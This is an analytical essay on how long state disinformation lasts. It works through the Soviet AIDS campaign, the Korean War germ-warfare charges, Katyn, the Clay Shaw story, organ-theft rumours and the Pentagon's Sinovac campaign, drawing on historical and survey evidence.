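Polls repeatedly find that the public is very worried about fake news, a worry the philosopher Daniel Williams calls a "societal panic". Some sceptics think that the worry itself lowers trust. Re: Russia argues that the reaction to Russia's 2016 campaign turned into a dispute over whether Donald Trump had won legitimately, deepened distrust of the electoral system, and left many Americans ready to believe that the 2020 election was fraudulent. The claim about 2020 is doubtful as an account of foreign influence, since Trump himself was loudly alleging fraud.

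Sceptics can consistently claim that foreign posts persuade hardly anyone but that warnings about them do persuade people. The warnings reach far more people than the posts and come from ministers and newspapers that people already follow, so on the sceptics' account of persuasion, the warnings should work better. Experiments can test whether the warnings also make people doubt true news.

Alarm also helps the people who run the campaigns. Pamment and Tsurtsumia found that countermeasures against the SDA did not work as intended and that the agency used them to strengthen its position. Rid told Quinta Jurecic of the Lawfare Podcast that collective fear of influence operations draws more players into the business: "We think there's a huge threat, therefore there actually is a significant threat."

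But a forgery that nobody exposes also goes on doing damage. Governments must identify a contractor before they can sanction it or ask a company to take down its sites. These measures can do some good. Hoyle and Šlerka report that traffic to the websites of the state media group Rossiya Segodnya fell by 74% on average after the European Union banned the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022. Colley's review found that such disruption can reduce the spread of material in the short term and raise the sponsor's costs, though nobody knows whether it deters future campaigns. Takedowns can also come too late. The provider hosting three copies of Wikipedia aimed at Armenia suspended them on 9 June 2026, two days after the country's election.

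Reporters can often reduce the harm from alarm without keeping quiet. A story that exposes a fake website can include the number of people who visited it, and if only forty did, the editor might reasonably decide to delay the story.

### Most of the evidence covers weeks or a few years

Hoyle and Šlerka, writing for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, reject the sceptical view. They point out that the KGB relied on cumulative effects over many years, whereas recent research tends to measure short-term ones, such as the effect of seeing certain tweets. Their own indicators include Western politicians and commentators who repeated Kremlin claims, but a politician may repeat a claim because he already believed it. Their better evidence includes British tabloid articles that copied text word for word from RT or Sputnik without attribution, because the source of the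 words is clear.

Sceptics' studies also come mostly from a few places, so their conclusion may not hold elsewhere. Colley notes that researchers concentrate on Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and Shapiro says that operations in conflict settings are almost completely unstudied. A 1982 FBI report found that Soviet active measures had no significant effect in the United States, but Dennis Kux, who reviewed the subject in 1985, thought they were most effective in Third World countries, where the Soviets could exploit existing anti-American feeling.

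Even a good study of one election would miss a slow decline. Suppose a campaign lowers the share of people who trust the health service by 0.3 percentage points a year, and none of the loss ever fades. Researchers who compare 1,500 exposed people with 1,500 others can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 3.6 points, so after a year they would correctly report no significant effect. After thirty years the loss would be 9 points. Some defenders of the cumulative view make a claim that is almost impossible to test. A Hybrid CoE analyst, for example, told Laine and colleagues that the effects may take years to become fully visible. But the sceptics' null results don't rule out the cumulative view. Whether small losses add up depends heavily on the decay rate, the share of an effect that disappears in each period. If half of the accumulated loss faded every year, the same campaign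 would never lower trust by more than 0.6 points.

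## Why the Soviet story about AIDS outlived the Soviet Union

The claim that American scientists built the AIDS virus is the usual example of disinformation with a lasting effect. The KGB promoted it in the 1980s, Moscow backed away from it in 1987, and Russian intelligence admitted the KGB's role in 1992. In a national survey published in 2005, more than a quarter of African Americans still agreed that AIDS came from a government laboratory. This counts as lasting damage by the KGB only to the extent that its campaign caused their belief, and many of them would probably have believed something similar anyway.

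HIV descends from viruses of African apes and monkeys. *Disinformation squared* (Geissler and Sprinkle, 2013), a long study of the campaign, cites genetic dating that puts the main strain's jump from chimpanzees to people at around 1908, long before anyone could splice genes. Nobody knew this in 1983. Doctors had first described AIDS only two years earlier, and researchers had only just tied it to a virus, so there was a data void, with little reliable information about the virus's origin.

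### From a New Delhi newspaper to American television

In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet daily in New Delhi, printed an anonymous letter that it attributed to a well-known American scientist. The writer claimed that American scientists had collected dangerous viruses in Zaire, Nigeria and Latin America, that experts at Fort Detrick, a US Army research centre in Maryland, had made a new weapon from them, and that Pakistan would be the next testing ground. According to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver*, Rid judges that the letter was about 80% fact and 20% forgery. The letter also built on a 1982 accusation in the Soviet journal *Literaturnaya Gazeta* that an American-run laboratory in Lahore was breeding disease-carrying mosquitoes. The uproar over that accusation forced the laboratory's director to leave Pakistan.

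The letter had very little effect in India, and its date is uncertain. The historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring give 17 July in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*. The copy that Geissler and Sprinkle obtained through the US State Department has 16 July handwritten on it. A British reporter wrote in 1986 that *Patriot* had never published the letter.

The KGB tried again two years later. On 7 September 1985 it sent Bulgarian state security a telegram, which Nehring later found in an archive in Sofia. The KGB said it wanted people abroad to think AIDS came from secret Pentagon experiments with a biological weapon that "spun out of control". As evidence it cited "facts" from the Indian press, which meant the *Patriot* letter. *Literaturnaya Gazeta* published the story on 30 October and also cited *Patriot*, which gave Soviet readers a foreign source even though the letter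 had failed in India. No surviving document shows who wrote the letter. According to The MIT Press Reader, the KGB had most likely started the campaign by 1983, but the telegram is the earliest conclusive evidence.

More respectable people then began to spread the story. John Seale, a former consultant in venereal disease at two London hospitals, wrote in a medical journal in August 1985 that the virus had probably crossed from a monkey. By December he was saying that it might have come from a laboratory. Moscow Radio reported this on its English service as a firm conclusion and linked it to American weapons research. The émigré biologist Zhores Medvedev complained about the broadcast in the same medical journal, and Seale replied that two articles in *Literaturnaya Gazeta* had led him to take the idea seriously. He added that a Moscow laboratory might equally have made the virus.

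Jakob Segal was much more influential. He was a Soviet biologist who had retired from a professorship in East Germany, and he worked on the theory with his wife Lilli, also a scientist. They argued that HIV was a hybrid of a human virus, HTLV-I, and a sheep virus, maedi-visna. Segal told Seale in May 1986 that no known natural process could produce such a hybrid but gene splicing easily could. This would have been a serious argument if HIV were a hybrid, but researchers have since traced it to closely related viruses in African apes and monkeys instead.

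That August and September, delegates and journalists at a summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Harare, Zimbabwe, received copies of the Segals' study in a brochure titled "AIDS: USA home-made evil, NOT out of AFRICA". Many African leaders and journalists welcomed it. Western scientists were saying, correctly, that HIV had originated in Africa. Many Africans heard this as blame, and the Segals gave them an alternative that looked scientific.

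On 26 October the British tabloid *Sunday Express* ran a story based on an interview with Segal. Rid counted more than forty articles worldwide in the first three months of 1987, which is not many for a global campaign. But on 30 March the *CBS Evening News* reported the Soviet allegation without a response from the US government, and that broadcast probably reached more Americans than all the articles did.

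A Reagan administration working group publicised Soviet forgeries and gave the AIDS story special attention. Secretary of State George Shultz confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, about it on 23 October 1987. A week later the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya* published an article by two Soviet scientists who denied that AIDS was man-made. The timing suggests that American pressure was the main reason for the denial, but East Carolina University's account gives another. AIDS was spreading inside the Soviet Union by then, and Soviet doctors needed accurate information.

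### What the Stasi contributed

Most journalists call the campaign "Operation Infektion". The Stasi, East Germany's security service, called its part "Denver" and registered that name in July 1986. The wrong name came from Günter Bohnsack, a former Stasi officer whose office had no direct part in the campaign, and it has persisted despite correction. Selvage and Nehring did not find it in any Bulgarian or East German file on AIDS, but a Google search in 2019 for the name together with "AIDS" and "KGB" returned 86,700 results.

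Historians also disagree about how much the Stasi achieved. Geissler and Sprinkle found no Stasi document that mentioned the Fort Detrick story before 1986, by which time newspapers in several countries had printed it. They concluded that Segal acted on his own and that Stasi officers claimed successes that were not theirs. Some senior officers found the story embarrassing, because East Germany wanted a reputation for serious science. The title of Geissler and Sprinkle's paper, *Disinformation squared*, refers to disinformation about disinformation. Former officers boasted about their role, and writers who assumed that the Stasi was formidable believed them.

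Selvage and Nehring think the Stasi played a larger role. The Stasi opened a security file on East German AIDS and genetics researchers on 6 September 1985, one day before the KGB's telegram, and apparently registered the Segals in it. By the summer of 1986 it had listed one or both of them as "contact persons", a status they could hold without knowing who they were dealing with. Wolfgang Mutz, a deputy head of the disinformation department, told the Bulgarians that his service had drawn Segal to the subject. Geissler and Sprinkle replied in *Were our critics right about the Stasi?* (2019) that three officers had taken an interest and that their efforts were "late, limited, inept, and inconsequential".

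Mutz's claim is weak evidence because he had reason to impress a partner service. The date of the security file is more suggestive, but the Stasi opened such files to protect scientists from foreign spies, so it might have opened this one anyway. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch lost about 90% of its files in 1989 and 1990, including the one on Denver, so the dispute may never be settled.

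Both sides agree that the KGB ran a campaign. Their dispute matters to the story's survival because Segal kept insisting that Americans had made the virus until he died in 1995, eight years after the Soviet retreat. If Geissler and Sprinkle are right, the story's most effective promoter sincerely believed it and was not directed by any intelligence service, so an order from Moscow would not have stopped him.

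### Belief after the campaign ended

Most of the surveys come from the United States. Klonoff and Landrine (1999), in *Do Blacks Believe That HIV/AIDS Is a Government Conspiracy against Them?*, gave a questionnaire to 520 Black adults in ten randomly selected census tracts. Bogart and Thorburn (2005), in *Are HIV/AIDS Conspiracy Beliefs a Barrier to HIV Prevention Among African Americans?*, telephoned a random national sample of 500 African Americans aged 15 to 44. The review *Health conspiracy theories* summarises a study by Russell and colleagues that covered four American cities in 1999–2000 and three in 2003. *Conspiracy beliefs and knowledge about HIV origins among adolescents in Soweto* reports a South African survey of 830 teenagers, conducted between 2010 and 2012.

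| Survey | Belief | Share who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Klonoff and Landrine, Black adults | The government developed HIV to exterminate Black people | 27% |
| Russell and colleagues, Black adults, 1999–2000 | The "AIDS origin" conspiracy story | 27.8% |
| Russell and colleagues, Black adults, 2003 | The same story | 34.1% |
| Bogart and Thorburn, African Americans aged 15–44 | HIV is a man-made virus | 48.2% |
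| Bogart and Thorburn, same people | AIDS was produced in a government laboratory | 26.6% |
| Bogart and Thorburn, same people | The government created AIDS to control the Black population | 16.2% |
| Bogart and Thorburn, same people | The CIA created and spread HIV | 12.0% |
| Soweto teenagers, 2010–2012 | HIV came from the US government | 2.3% |

The 27% figure comes from *Source of a Different Color*, a POZ magazine report on Klonoff and Landrine's study. The details of Bogart and Thorburn's results come from PRB, an American population research organisation.

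Among Bogart and Thorburn's 500 people, agreement ranged from 12% to 48%, depending on how specifically the accusation was worded. A New York Times/WCBS-TV poll of 408 African Americans, reported by Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, found that 29% believed someone had deliberately created the virus in a laboratory to infect Black people, which is close to Klonoff and Landrine's result for a similar claim.

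These surveys show no sign that belief was fading. Russell and colleagues found a rise among Black adults, though the later survey covered one city fewer, which could explain some or all of the rise. Among Hispanic adults the share fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%.

The Soweto figure isn't comparable with the others, because the American researchers offered people a theory and asked whether they agreed, which tends to produce more agreement than asking them where HIV came from. The Soweto teenagers were also too young to have encountered the campaign. In all, 8.6% of them gave some conspiracy theory, including theories involving a vaccine, the drug industry or outer space. Only 20.2% correctly named monkeys or apes, and the largest group, 45.1%, were unsure. Almost thirty years after the *Patriot* letter, a sponsor with a new story about HIV would still have found many teenagers who had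 no explanation of their own.

### Whether belief changed what people did

Selvage and Nehring argue that the KGB and Stasi bear some responsibility for deaths from AIDS. They quote Nicoli Nattrass, a South African researcher, who wrote that conspiracy beliefs are associated with risky sex, not testing for HIV and not keeping to treatment. The results of individual studies are more mixed than this suggests, and nearly all the studies measured beliefs and behaviour at the same time, so they can't show which came first.

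Bogart and Thorburn found that men with stronger conspiracy beliefs were less likely to use condoms consistently, but found no such link among women, according to RAND's *Conspiracy Beliefs Among African Americans Deter Condom Use* (2005). That title overstates the finding, because a telephone survey can't establish that the beliefs deter condom use. Patricia Turner, who studies rumours in African American communities, told PRB that a man who already dislikes condoms may use the theory to justify not using them.

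Some studies of HIV testing found the opposite. The review *Which Psychological Factors are Related to HIV Testing?* includes a study by Bohnert and Latkin of 1,430 African Americans in an urban area, many of whom used drugs. Those who believed the AIDS stories had about half the odds of never having taken an HIV test. *Health conspiracy theories* includes a survey by Ford and colleagues of 226 people aged 50 or over who were at risk of infection. Those who believed the stories were more likely to have been tested, while those who mistrusted the government were less likely.

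The second result fits the port town, where the distrustful neighbour ignores the health service and the woman who believes in the solvent does not. Someone who thinks the government built a deadly virus also has a good reason to find out whether he has caught it. Turner used this reasoning when she advised doctors in San Francisco not to dispute the virus's origin, but to tell patients that they still don't want to get it, wherever it came from.

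A study in the review *How populist-aligned views affect receipt of non-COVID-19-related public health interventions* compared patients' conspiracy scores with their treatment. Scores averaged 16.2 among patients who had never received antiretroviral drugs and 16.7 among those who had, which is no real difference. Patients who often failed to refill their prescriptions scored 18.8, against 15.4 for the rest, but chance could easily explain a gap of that size in this sample. Russell and colleagues found that conspiracy believers were no less likely to take part in medical research.

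The clearest reports of harm come from interviews in Africa. According to *A systematic review of qualitative findings on factors enabling and deterring uptake*, some people in Mali and Zambia avoided HIV tests because they saw the disease as a Western plot. A 23-year-old Malian man who had not taken a test said the West had invented AIDS to sell condoms. But his theory, which leaves nothing to test for, is almost the reverse of the KGB's story of a real and lethal virus from Fort Detrick.

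The same difficulty applies to the largest figure in this literature, an estimate cited by Selvage that up to 300,000 additional South Africans died because President Thabo Mbeki's government delayed antiretroviral treatment. Mbeki and his health minister had picked up several theories from the internet, including the Fort Detrick story. Selvage argues that people who think scientists lied about the virus's origin won't trust their medical advice either. That may be part of it, but Mbeki's public doubts about whether HIV causes AIDS led much more directly to a refusal of drugs that attack HIV. Blaming the KGB for those deaths goes well beyond the evidence.

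### New diseases, same plot

After the 1992 admission, Russian state media could not easily repeat the AIDS story as their own, so they tended to tell the same story about other diseases, such as Ebola in 2014. When Selvage pointed out the resemblance to the AIDS story in an interview with the American broadcaster Voice of America, RT reposted the video on its site, where many commenters repeated the Ebola claim.

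In 2018 Russian media accused the Richard Lugar Center, an American-funded public health laboratory in Georgia, of testing biological weapons on Georgians and endangering Russia. The laboratory had originally worked on securing material left over from the Soviet Union's own biological weapons programme. The accusation had the same plot as the *Patriot* letter, in which Americans experiment in the country next door and the disease is about to cross the border. Russian outlets sometimes reused the AIDS story itself, as in February 2018, when the French edition of Sputnik cited Segal's theory in an article about American military bases. When Covid-19 arrived, Russian and Chinese propagandists used the plot of the *Patriot* letter again.

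This reuse is poor evidence that false beliefs last by themselves, because Russia kept returning to the story after the Soviet Union ended. It had similar aims and some of the same habits. A fairer test would be a story that nobody still had a reason to promote.

### How much of the belief was the KGB's doing

Selvage and Nehring propose tracing the KGB's influence through mentions of Fort Detrick. American rumours of a government role in AIDS already existed in 1983, but the KGB popularised the claim that scientists made the virus at Fort Detrick. A website that names Fort Detrick therefore shows at least indirect KGB influence.

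A mention of Fort Detrick is imperfect evidence that someone's belief came from the KGB. The army's research institute for infectious diseases is there, so a suspicious American could have connected it to AIDS on their own. The American political extremist Lyndon LaRouche also promoted a version in which Soviet agents had infiltrated American health institutions and made the virus at Fort Detrick. Selvage thinks LaRouche and the KGB borrowed from each other. A believer today may have picked up the name from LaRouche's followers, in which case the KGB is at most a distant source.

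The tracer also can't show why somebody believes the story. In March 1986 two American brothers, Robert and Theodore Strecker, warned that US health officials had joined with the World Health Organization to attack America with the virus. They wanted communist scientists removed from laboratories, which was not Moscow's position. Two years later Robert Strecker released a video that cited Segal and Fort Detrick in support. The tracer would correctly detect Soviet influence in the video, but Strecker was convinced before he cited Segal.

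None of the survey questions above mention Fort Detrick, so it can't serve as a tracer here, but their wording gives a rough substitute. The KGB's telegram described an experiment that went wrong, whereas rumours among gay Americans in 1983 described deliberate killing, and later rumours among African Americans were similar. In Bogart and Thorburn's survey, 26.6% blamed a government laboratory, and 16.2% thought the government had created AIDS to control Black people. At least 10.4% therefore blamed a laboratory without believing in that plan, which is the view closest to the KGB's version. Even they may not have got the idea from Moscow. A West German biologist writing under a pseudonym in November 1984 and a Green member of the West German parliament in January 1985 had both suggested a laboratory accident before the KGB relaunched its campaign.

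African Americans also had good reasons to suspect their government. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in about 400 poor Black men in Alabama and withheld treatment, even after penicillin had proved effective. Many writers trace AIDS conspiracy beliefs to this Tuskegee study. However, *Is there a legacy of the U.S. Public Health Syphilis Study* (Cochran, 2013) reports a telephone survey of 510 African Americans and 253 Latinos in low-income parts of Los Angeles, in which few people in either group had heard of Tuskegee. African Americans were more likely than Latinos to endorse the conspiracy theories. Most believers there must have had other grounds for distrust, perhaps including their own treatment by doctors and officials.

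Distrust of the US government helps to explain why Moscow's 1992 admission changed so little. According to aidsmap's *African American people's AIDS conspiracy beliefs*, a researcher who studied these stories found that they grow out of a deep, historically rooted distrust of the government, and that facts are unlikely to reassure the people who believe them. People who suspected Washington because of its past conduct were not relying on Moscow's word, so Moscow's retraction gave them no reason to reconsider.

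The KGB probably contributed more outside the United States, where it gave the story to journalists in Africa and Asia who had their own reasons to want it. In a 1987 telegram, it told the Bulgarians that the Segals' writings had "gained considerable resonance in African countries". The KGB was judging its own work, but the story's reception in Harare supports the claim. There is much less survey evidence from African and Asian countries than from the United States, and researchers have no measure of belief from before the campaign to compare it with. They have also never had access to the KGB's foreign intelligence archive, which might show where else the KGB placed the story.

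## Which other official falsehoods lasted and which faded

Researchers study the AIDS story because it lasted, so it can't show by itself what makes a falsehood last. It helps to compare the story with other official falsehoods, including some that people stopped believing. Whether a falsehood lasts seems likely to depend on whether a state still repeats it, whether it fits a real grievance, whether local people took it up, and how hard it is to check.

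### A charge that China still repeats

On 22 February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea's foreign minister accused the United States of dropping insects infected with plague and cholera from aircraft. Two weeks later China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, claimed that 448 American aircraft had spread germs over north-east China in less than a week. *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016) reports that a quarter of Soviet media coverage that spring was about the allegations. China and North Korea refused to let the World Health Organization or the Red Cross investigate on site. They instead invited sympathetic delegations, including a scientific commission under the British scientist Joseph Needham, which published a 669-page report without doing any fieldwork of its own.

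The main evidence that the charge was false came out in 1998, when historians published twelve Soviet documents. In one, dated 2 May 1953, the Soviet leadership told Mao that "the accusations against the Americans were fictitious". The texts were handwritten copies made in a Moscow archive, and the Cold War International History Project, which published them in English, warned that nobody had checked them against the originals. People who believe the charge emphasize this, and *On the Biological Warfare “Hoax” Thesis* calls the documents forgeries. That objection is weaker now. In 2010 a Russian state archive published telegrams between Mao and Stalin on the subject, and two other Soviet records confirm that the leadership discussed the allegations on 24 April 1953, as the copied papers had indicated.

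The best Chinese witness is Wu Zhili, who headed the health division of the Chinese army in Korea. In *The Bacteriological War of 1952 is a False Alarm* (Wu, 1997), he recalls that soldiers found fleas and flies on the snow in January 1952. His laboratory grew no harmful bacteria from them, and the fleas turned out to be snow fleas, which are common on Korean snow in winter. Wu thinks China's leaders sincerely believed in the attack at first, whereas Leitenberg thinks any honest mistake lasted about a week. Either way, Chinese officers then fabricated evidence. One of Wu's assistants spent five days fetching two tubes of plague bacteria so that plague would "appear". When Zhou later asked a deputy commander whether he had played tricks, the man answered, "Yes, otherwise we wouldn't have had anything to report."

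In 1986 the army's wartime chief of staff, who was ill, asked Wu to tell the editors of a military encyclopedia that the Americans had not used germ weapons. When the editors sent someone to ask him about it, Wu lost his nerve and said only that there was not enough evidence. He wrote his memoir eleven years later but never tried to publish it, and a Chinese journal printed it in 2013, after his death. This is the third kind of damage, to the record, because the editors asked a man who knew the truth and he didn't tell them.

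Leitenberg counts at least eight Chinese and eight North Korean publications since 1998 that uphold the charge, some of them by sympathetic groups abroad. The Washington Times (2021) reported on a Chinese television drama that revived it, and Zhao repeated it in the state newspaper China Daily in *After cover-ups, truth out on US germ warfare* (2022). It also has independent believers. Kaye argued in *U.S. Anthrax Bombings of China During the Korean War* (November 2026) that eyewitnesses, laboratory tests and declassified CIA reports support it. In 2008 one Chinese military historian summarised some of the Soviet documents and concluded only that "we cannot deny" American use, but his revised article of 2010 left out both the summary and the softer conclusion.

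Nobody seems to have polled Chinese people on the question, so there is better evidence that the claim is repeated than that people believe it. The grievance behind it is real, since Japan used germ weapons in China during the Second World War and the United States later shielded Shiro Ishii, who led the Japanese programme, from prosecution in return for his data.

### An admission that most Russians missed

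In spring 1940 the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, shot at least 21,768 Polish prisoners, many of them army officers. German troops found some of the graves in 1943, in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. Moscow blamed the Germans, and Stalin maintained this during the Nuremberg trials, according to the Hoover Institution. The Soviet news agency admitted the NKVD's guilt on 13 April 1990, according to *Stosunek współczesnych Rosjan do Zbrodni Katyńskiej* (Żelazko 2022), a Polish article on Russian attitudes to the massacre. Two years later Russia gave Poland a copy of the Politburo's decision to shoot the prisoners.

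The false claim that Nazi Germany carried out the Katyn massacre outlasted Moscow's admission of responsibility in 1990. The Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, asked about Katyn in April 2010, days after a plane crash killed Poland's president on his way to a ceremony there. openDemocracy's *After the plane crash* reports that only 24% of Russians knew Moscow had accepted responsibility, and 47% had no opinion on who the killers were. Among people over 25 with an opinion, twice as many blamed Stalin's side as Hitler's, which works out at roughly a third of that age group against a sixth. Among people under 25, 21% named the Soviet leadership and 23% Hitler's government.

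The figure for young people is odd because they were small children or not yet born when the Soviet Union confessed, so they can't have learned the lie from the original campaign. Some probably heard it from Russian writers and politicians who still defend it. Żelazko lists several, including a Communist member of parliament. Others may have guessed, since a young Russian who knows nothing about Katyn could reasonably assume that the Nazis carried out a massacre in a wartime forest. A survey that offers two culprits can't separate these groups. Ignorance was much more common than false belief, and the state contributed to it by keeping the truth out of print for almost fifty years.

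Moscow also admitted its guilt only half-heartedly. In November 1990 Gorbachev ordered a search for material that would incriminate Poland, as a counterweight to Katyn, and articles appeared about Soviet soldiers who had died in Polish captivity around 1920. In 2010 Vladimir Putin called the Katyn killings a crime, but also suggested that Stalin was avenging those soldiers. In the Levada survey 65% of Russians did not know that Putin had accepted Russian responsibility, yet more than 10% named the war of 1920 as a main problem between the two countries, an answer that had not appeared in earlier surveys.

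In November 2010 the Russian parliament blamed Stalin by name for the Katyn massacre, despite what The Moscow Times (2010) called virulent opposition. Poland's foreign ministry said there was "no way back" from a truthful dialogue. In May 2020 activists took down two plaques from the former NKVD building in Tver. One commemorated the Poles killed there, and a prosecutor had argued that documented facts did not support its text.

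Poland's communist government also taught the Soviet version, but Poles who were independent of the government kept the true account alive. CBOS's *The Katyn Massacre and Polish‑Russian Relations* (2020) found that 97% of Poles surveyed knew something about the massacre and most blamed the Russians. The victims were Polish, many families had lost someone, and few Poles trusted Moscow. Russians had a motive to prefer the false account, because their own state committed the massacre. The Polish state also promotes the true account. Instytut Pamięci Narodowej's *Opowiadamy Polskę światu* announced that a Polish state institute's article on the falsification of Katyn would go to media in more than sixty countries for the 85th anniversary.

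Poles and Russians are further from agreeing on recent history than they were after the plane crash. CBOS asked Poles whether the two nations could agree on the main events of that history, for instance in a joint school textbook. In May 2010, 48% thought they could, but only 19% did in March 2020. Russia's war against Ukraine since 2014 probably explains much of the fall.

### Kennedy's murder and the stolen children

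In March 1967 *Paese Sera*, a left-wing newspaper in Rome, alleged that Clay Shaw had taken part in "pseudo-commercial" activities in Italy while on the board of a trading organisation there. Shaw was a New Orleans businessman whom the local district attorney, Jim Garrison, had just arrested for conspiring to kill President Kennedy. *Pravda* printed the story as "Clay Shaw of the CIA". Garrison leaked it to a New Orleans newspaper.

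Holland (2001) argues in *The Power of Disinformation* that the story was a lie with large consequences. He contends that the KGB used *Paese Sera* as an outlet, that the article convinced Garrison the CIA was behind Kennedy's murder, and that Oliver Stone then put Garrison's theory into the 1991 film *JFK*. Holland also notes a precedent from April 1961, when the same newspaper suggested that Washington was behind an attempted coup by French generals in Algiers, and *Pravda* cited it the next day.

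Holland's critics, most of whom believe in a conspiracy, attack both halves of this argument. Kennedys and King (2017) objects that the evidence of KGB authorship comes from Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected in 1992 and whose story some scholars doubt. JFK Facts' *Daily Beast goes for an unfounded JFK theory* says there is no evidence that the article influenced public opinion. Kennedys and King (2000) points out that the public has disbelieved the official inquiry, the Warren Commission, since the late 1960s, and that a committee of Congress rejected its finding of no conspiracy in 1978.

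The critics seem right about the article's effect but less convincing about who was behind it. *Pravda* repeatedly quoted a friendly newspaper, which fits a KGB plant but would also fit a left-wing newspaper that invented or misjudged its own stories. But Garrison arrested Shaw before the article appeared, so at most it changed whom he blamed. Americans also learned in 1975 that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders. That summer, The New York Review of Books described how a Senate inquiry had raised the suspicion that some officials had long treated assassination as normal. Pollsters usually ask whether there was a conspiracy, without mentioning Shaw or Italy, so their results can't show how much *Paese Sera* added to that belief.

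The rumour that rich foreigners adopt or kidnap poor children and kill them for their organs also has many sources, according to the Center for Inquiry (1999), which describes a related legend about adult travellers. Soviet media spread the version about children in the 1980s. Todd Leventhal, who tracked it for the US Information Agency, said in 1988 that the rumour was gruesome enough to keep going without help, but that Soviet involvement was producing more reports with a stronger anti-American slant. His agency admitted that it could not always tell deliberate falsehoods from honest mistakes.

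The worst violence came in Guatemala in 1994, three years after the Soviet Union ended. A crowd accused Melissa Larson, an American tourist, of stealing children and burned down the police station where officers had taken her for safety. A few weeks later, June Weinstock, another American, was photographing children at an Easter celebration when a boy wandered off. The Irish Times' *The organ trade* reports that a mob broke into the police station where she was sheltering and left her for dead, with eight stab wounds and a fractured skull. The same article says the stories have severely hindered international adoption.

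Parents in poor countries did have reason to fear for their children. *Urban Legend Makes International News* (Radford, 2011) explains that traffickers do buy and sell children, usually for labour or prostitution. Ofelia Calcetas-Santos, who reported on the subject for the United Nations in 1999, called the organ stories "rumors", but they were still making news in 2011. According to Donovan's *Stolen Body Parts*, one reason is that each report prompts an investigation, but the finding that nothing of the kind happened gets less publicity than the report.

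The rumour may also have made officials too quick to dismiss true reports. The US State Department classed stories of organ trafficking as "urban legend". The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes had interviewed people involved in a trade in organs, but in 2004 Leventhal called accounts such as hers "totally unsubstantiated". Much of her evidence was anecdotal, but brokers do buy kidneys from poor adults.

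### The Pentagon's campaign is too recent to judge

The US military's campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines is the most clearly attributable of these cases, because the Pentagon defended it. Reuters describes it as payback for Beijing's efforts to blame Washington for the pandemic. A senior officer told its reporters that the aim was to "drag China through the mud" and that public health was not a consideration. According to Scientific American's *The Pentagon’s Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility*, President Trump's defence secretary approved the operation and the Biden administration ended it.

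Reporters exposed this campaign about three years after it stopped, whereas Moscow took fifty years to admit to the Katyn massacre. Faster exposure doesn't guarantee that the damage was repaired, because Filipinos who saw the fake posts in 2020 may never have read the reports. Many of them were already wary of vaccines after a 2017 scandal over a dengue vaccine, and of China because of a territorial dispute. No one seems to have surveyed them on what they now believe about Sinovac or where they got the idea. If researchers found distrust of it today, they would struggle to tell how much came from the Pentagon and how much from those older causes.

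### Most forgeries are forgotten

Every case so far is famous except the Algiers story, and people write about falsehoods that caused trouble. To learn how often a state's lies last, researchers would need a list of them made before anyone knew the outcome.

The Active Measures Working Group, a part-time committee of American officials, set out in the 1980s to expose Soviet disinformation, using a method the Wilson Center calls "Report-Analyze-Publicize". *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) credits the group with exposing some covert operations and raising the political cost of others. Few people today could say what was alleged in two forgeries LSE lists from that period, an embassy report about American plans to overthrow the government of Ghana and embassy cables that implicated Washington in the attempt to murder the Pope.

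Most forgeries would probably have faded even without being exposed, because the quarrel they were made for ended. The organ rumour and the AIDS story both lasted, even though American officials publicly rebutted them too.

The share of official falsehoods that last can't be measured properly, but two crude estimates give a rough range. Leitenberg's history mentions five accusations that communist states made against the United States between 1949 and 1952: plague tests on Inuit people in Alaska, Colorado beetles dropped on East European potato fields, smallpox in North Korea, poison gas in Korea, and the infected insects. Only the insect accusation still has a large literature defending it. One in five is certainly too high as a general rate, since he mentions the other four because of the one that lasted. Bittman gives a total of more than ten thousand Soviet bloc operations. If a hundred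 of those still had believers, which seems generous, the rate would be under 1%. This may be too low, because a sponsor can use many operations to spread one story, and some operations were meant only to mislead a ministry briefly.

Defectors' accounts are also biased toward operations that worked, since a former disinformation officer has little reason to write about a forged letter that no editor would print. The most successful forgeries are missing from the records altogether, because a forgery that nobody ever suspected appears in history books as fact. The Soviet lie about Katyn could have stayed in Russian history books that way if Moscow had destroyed the file.

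### Which features go with survival

The table adds the Algiers story as an example of a falsehood that faded, and lists Katyn as two cases because the outcomes were so different.

| Falsehood | State still repeats it | Real grievance behind it | Local people took it up | Hard to check | Belief now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US germ warfare in Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until 1998 | Official line in China, no polls |
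| Germans did Katyn (Russia) | In part | No, but it spares national pride | Yes | Yes, until 1990 | About a sixth of adults over 25 in 2010, and 23% of younger ones |
| Germans did Katyn (Poland) | No | No | Few | Yes, until 1990 | Very little |
| CIA link to Shaw | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unmeasured |
| Children killed for organs | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | In the news in 2011 |
| Danger of Sinovac | No | Yes | Unknown | No | Unknown |
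| CIA behind the Algiers coup | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely forgotten |

Difficulty of checking does little to explain which falsehoods lasted, since the Algiers story was also hard to check and it faded. A sponsor can also make checking difficult, as China did when it kept out the Red Cross, and people went on believing in germ warfare and in German guilt at Katyn after documents had settled both questions. Continued repetition by a state coincided with survival in Korea and to some extent in Russia, but the organ rumour lasted without it, as did the AIDS story in the United States.

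The Algiers story drew on a grievance and had a willing newspaper, but it faded after France left Algeria in 1962, when nobody had much use for it any more. The stories that lasted all have people who can still use them. Beijing can use the germ warfare story in any quarrel with Washington, and a Russian nationalist can use German guilt to defend Stalin. A frightened parent in Guatemala had a use for the organ rumour whenever a child went missing. This pattern suggests that a state's repetition matters mainly because the state is one such user, and others can take its place. That supports the sceptics on one point, because the sponsor's own contribution may be small where a story has many other users. Korea supports the other side, because without the officers who manufactured the evidence, the germ warfare story would have rested only on some snow fleas and a worried telegram.

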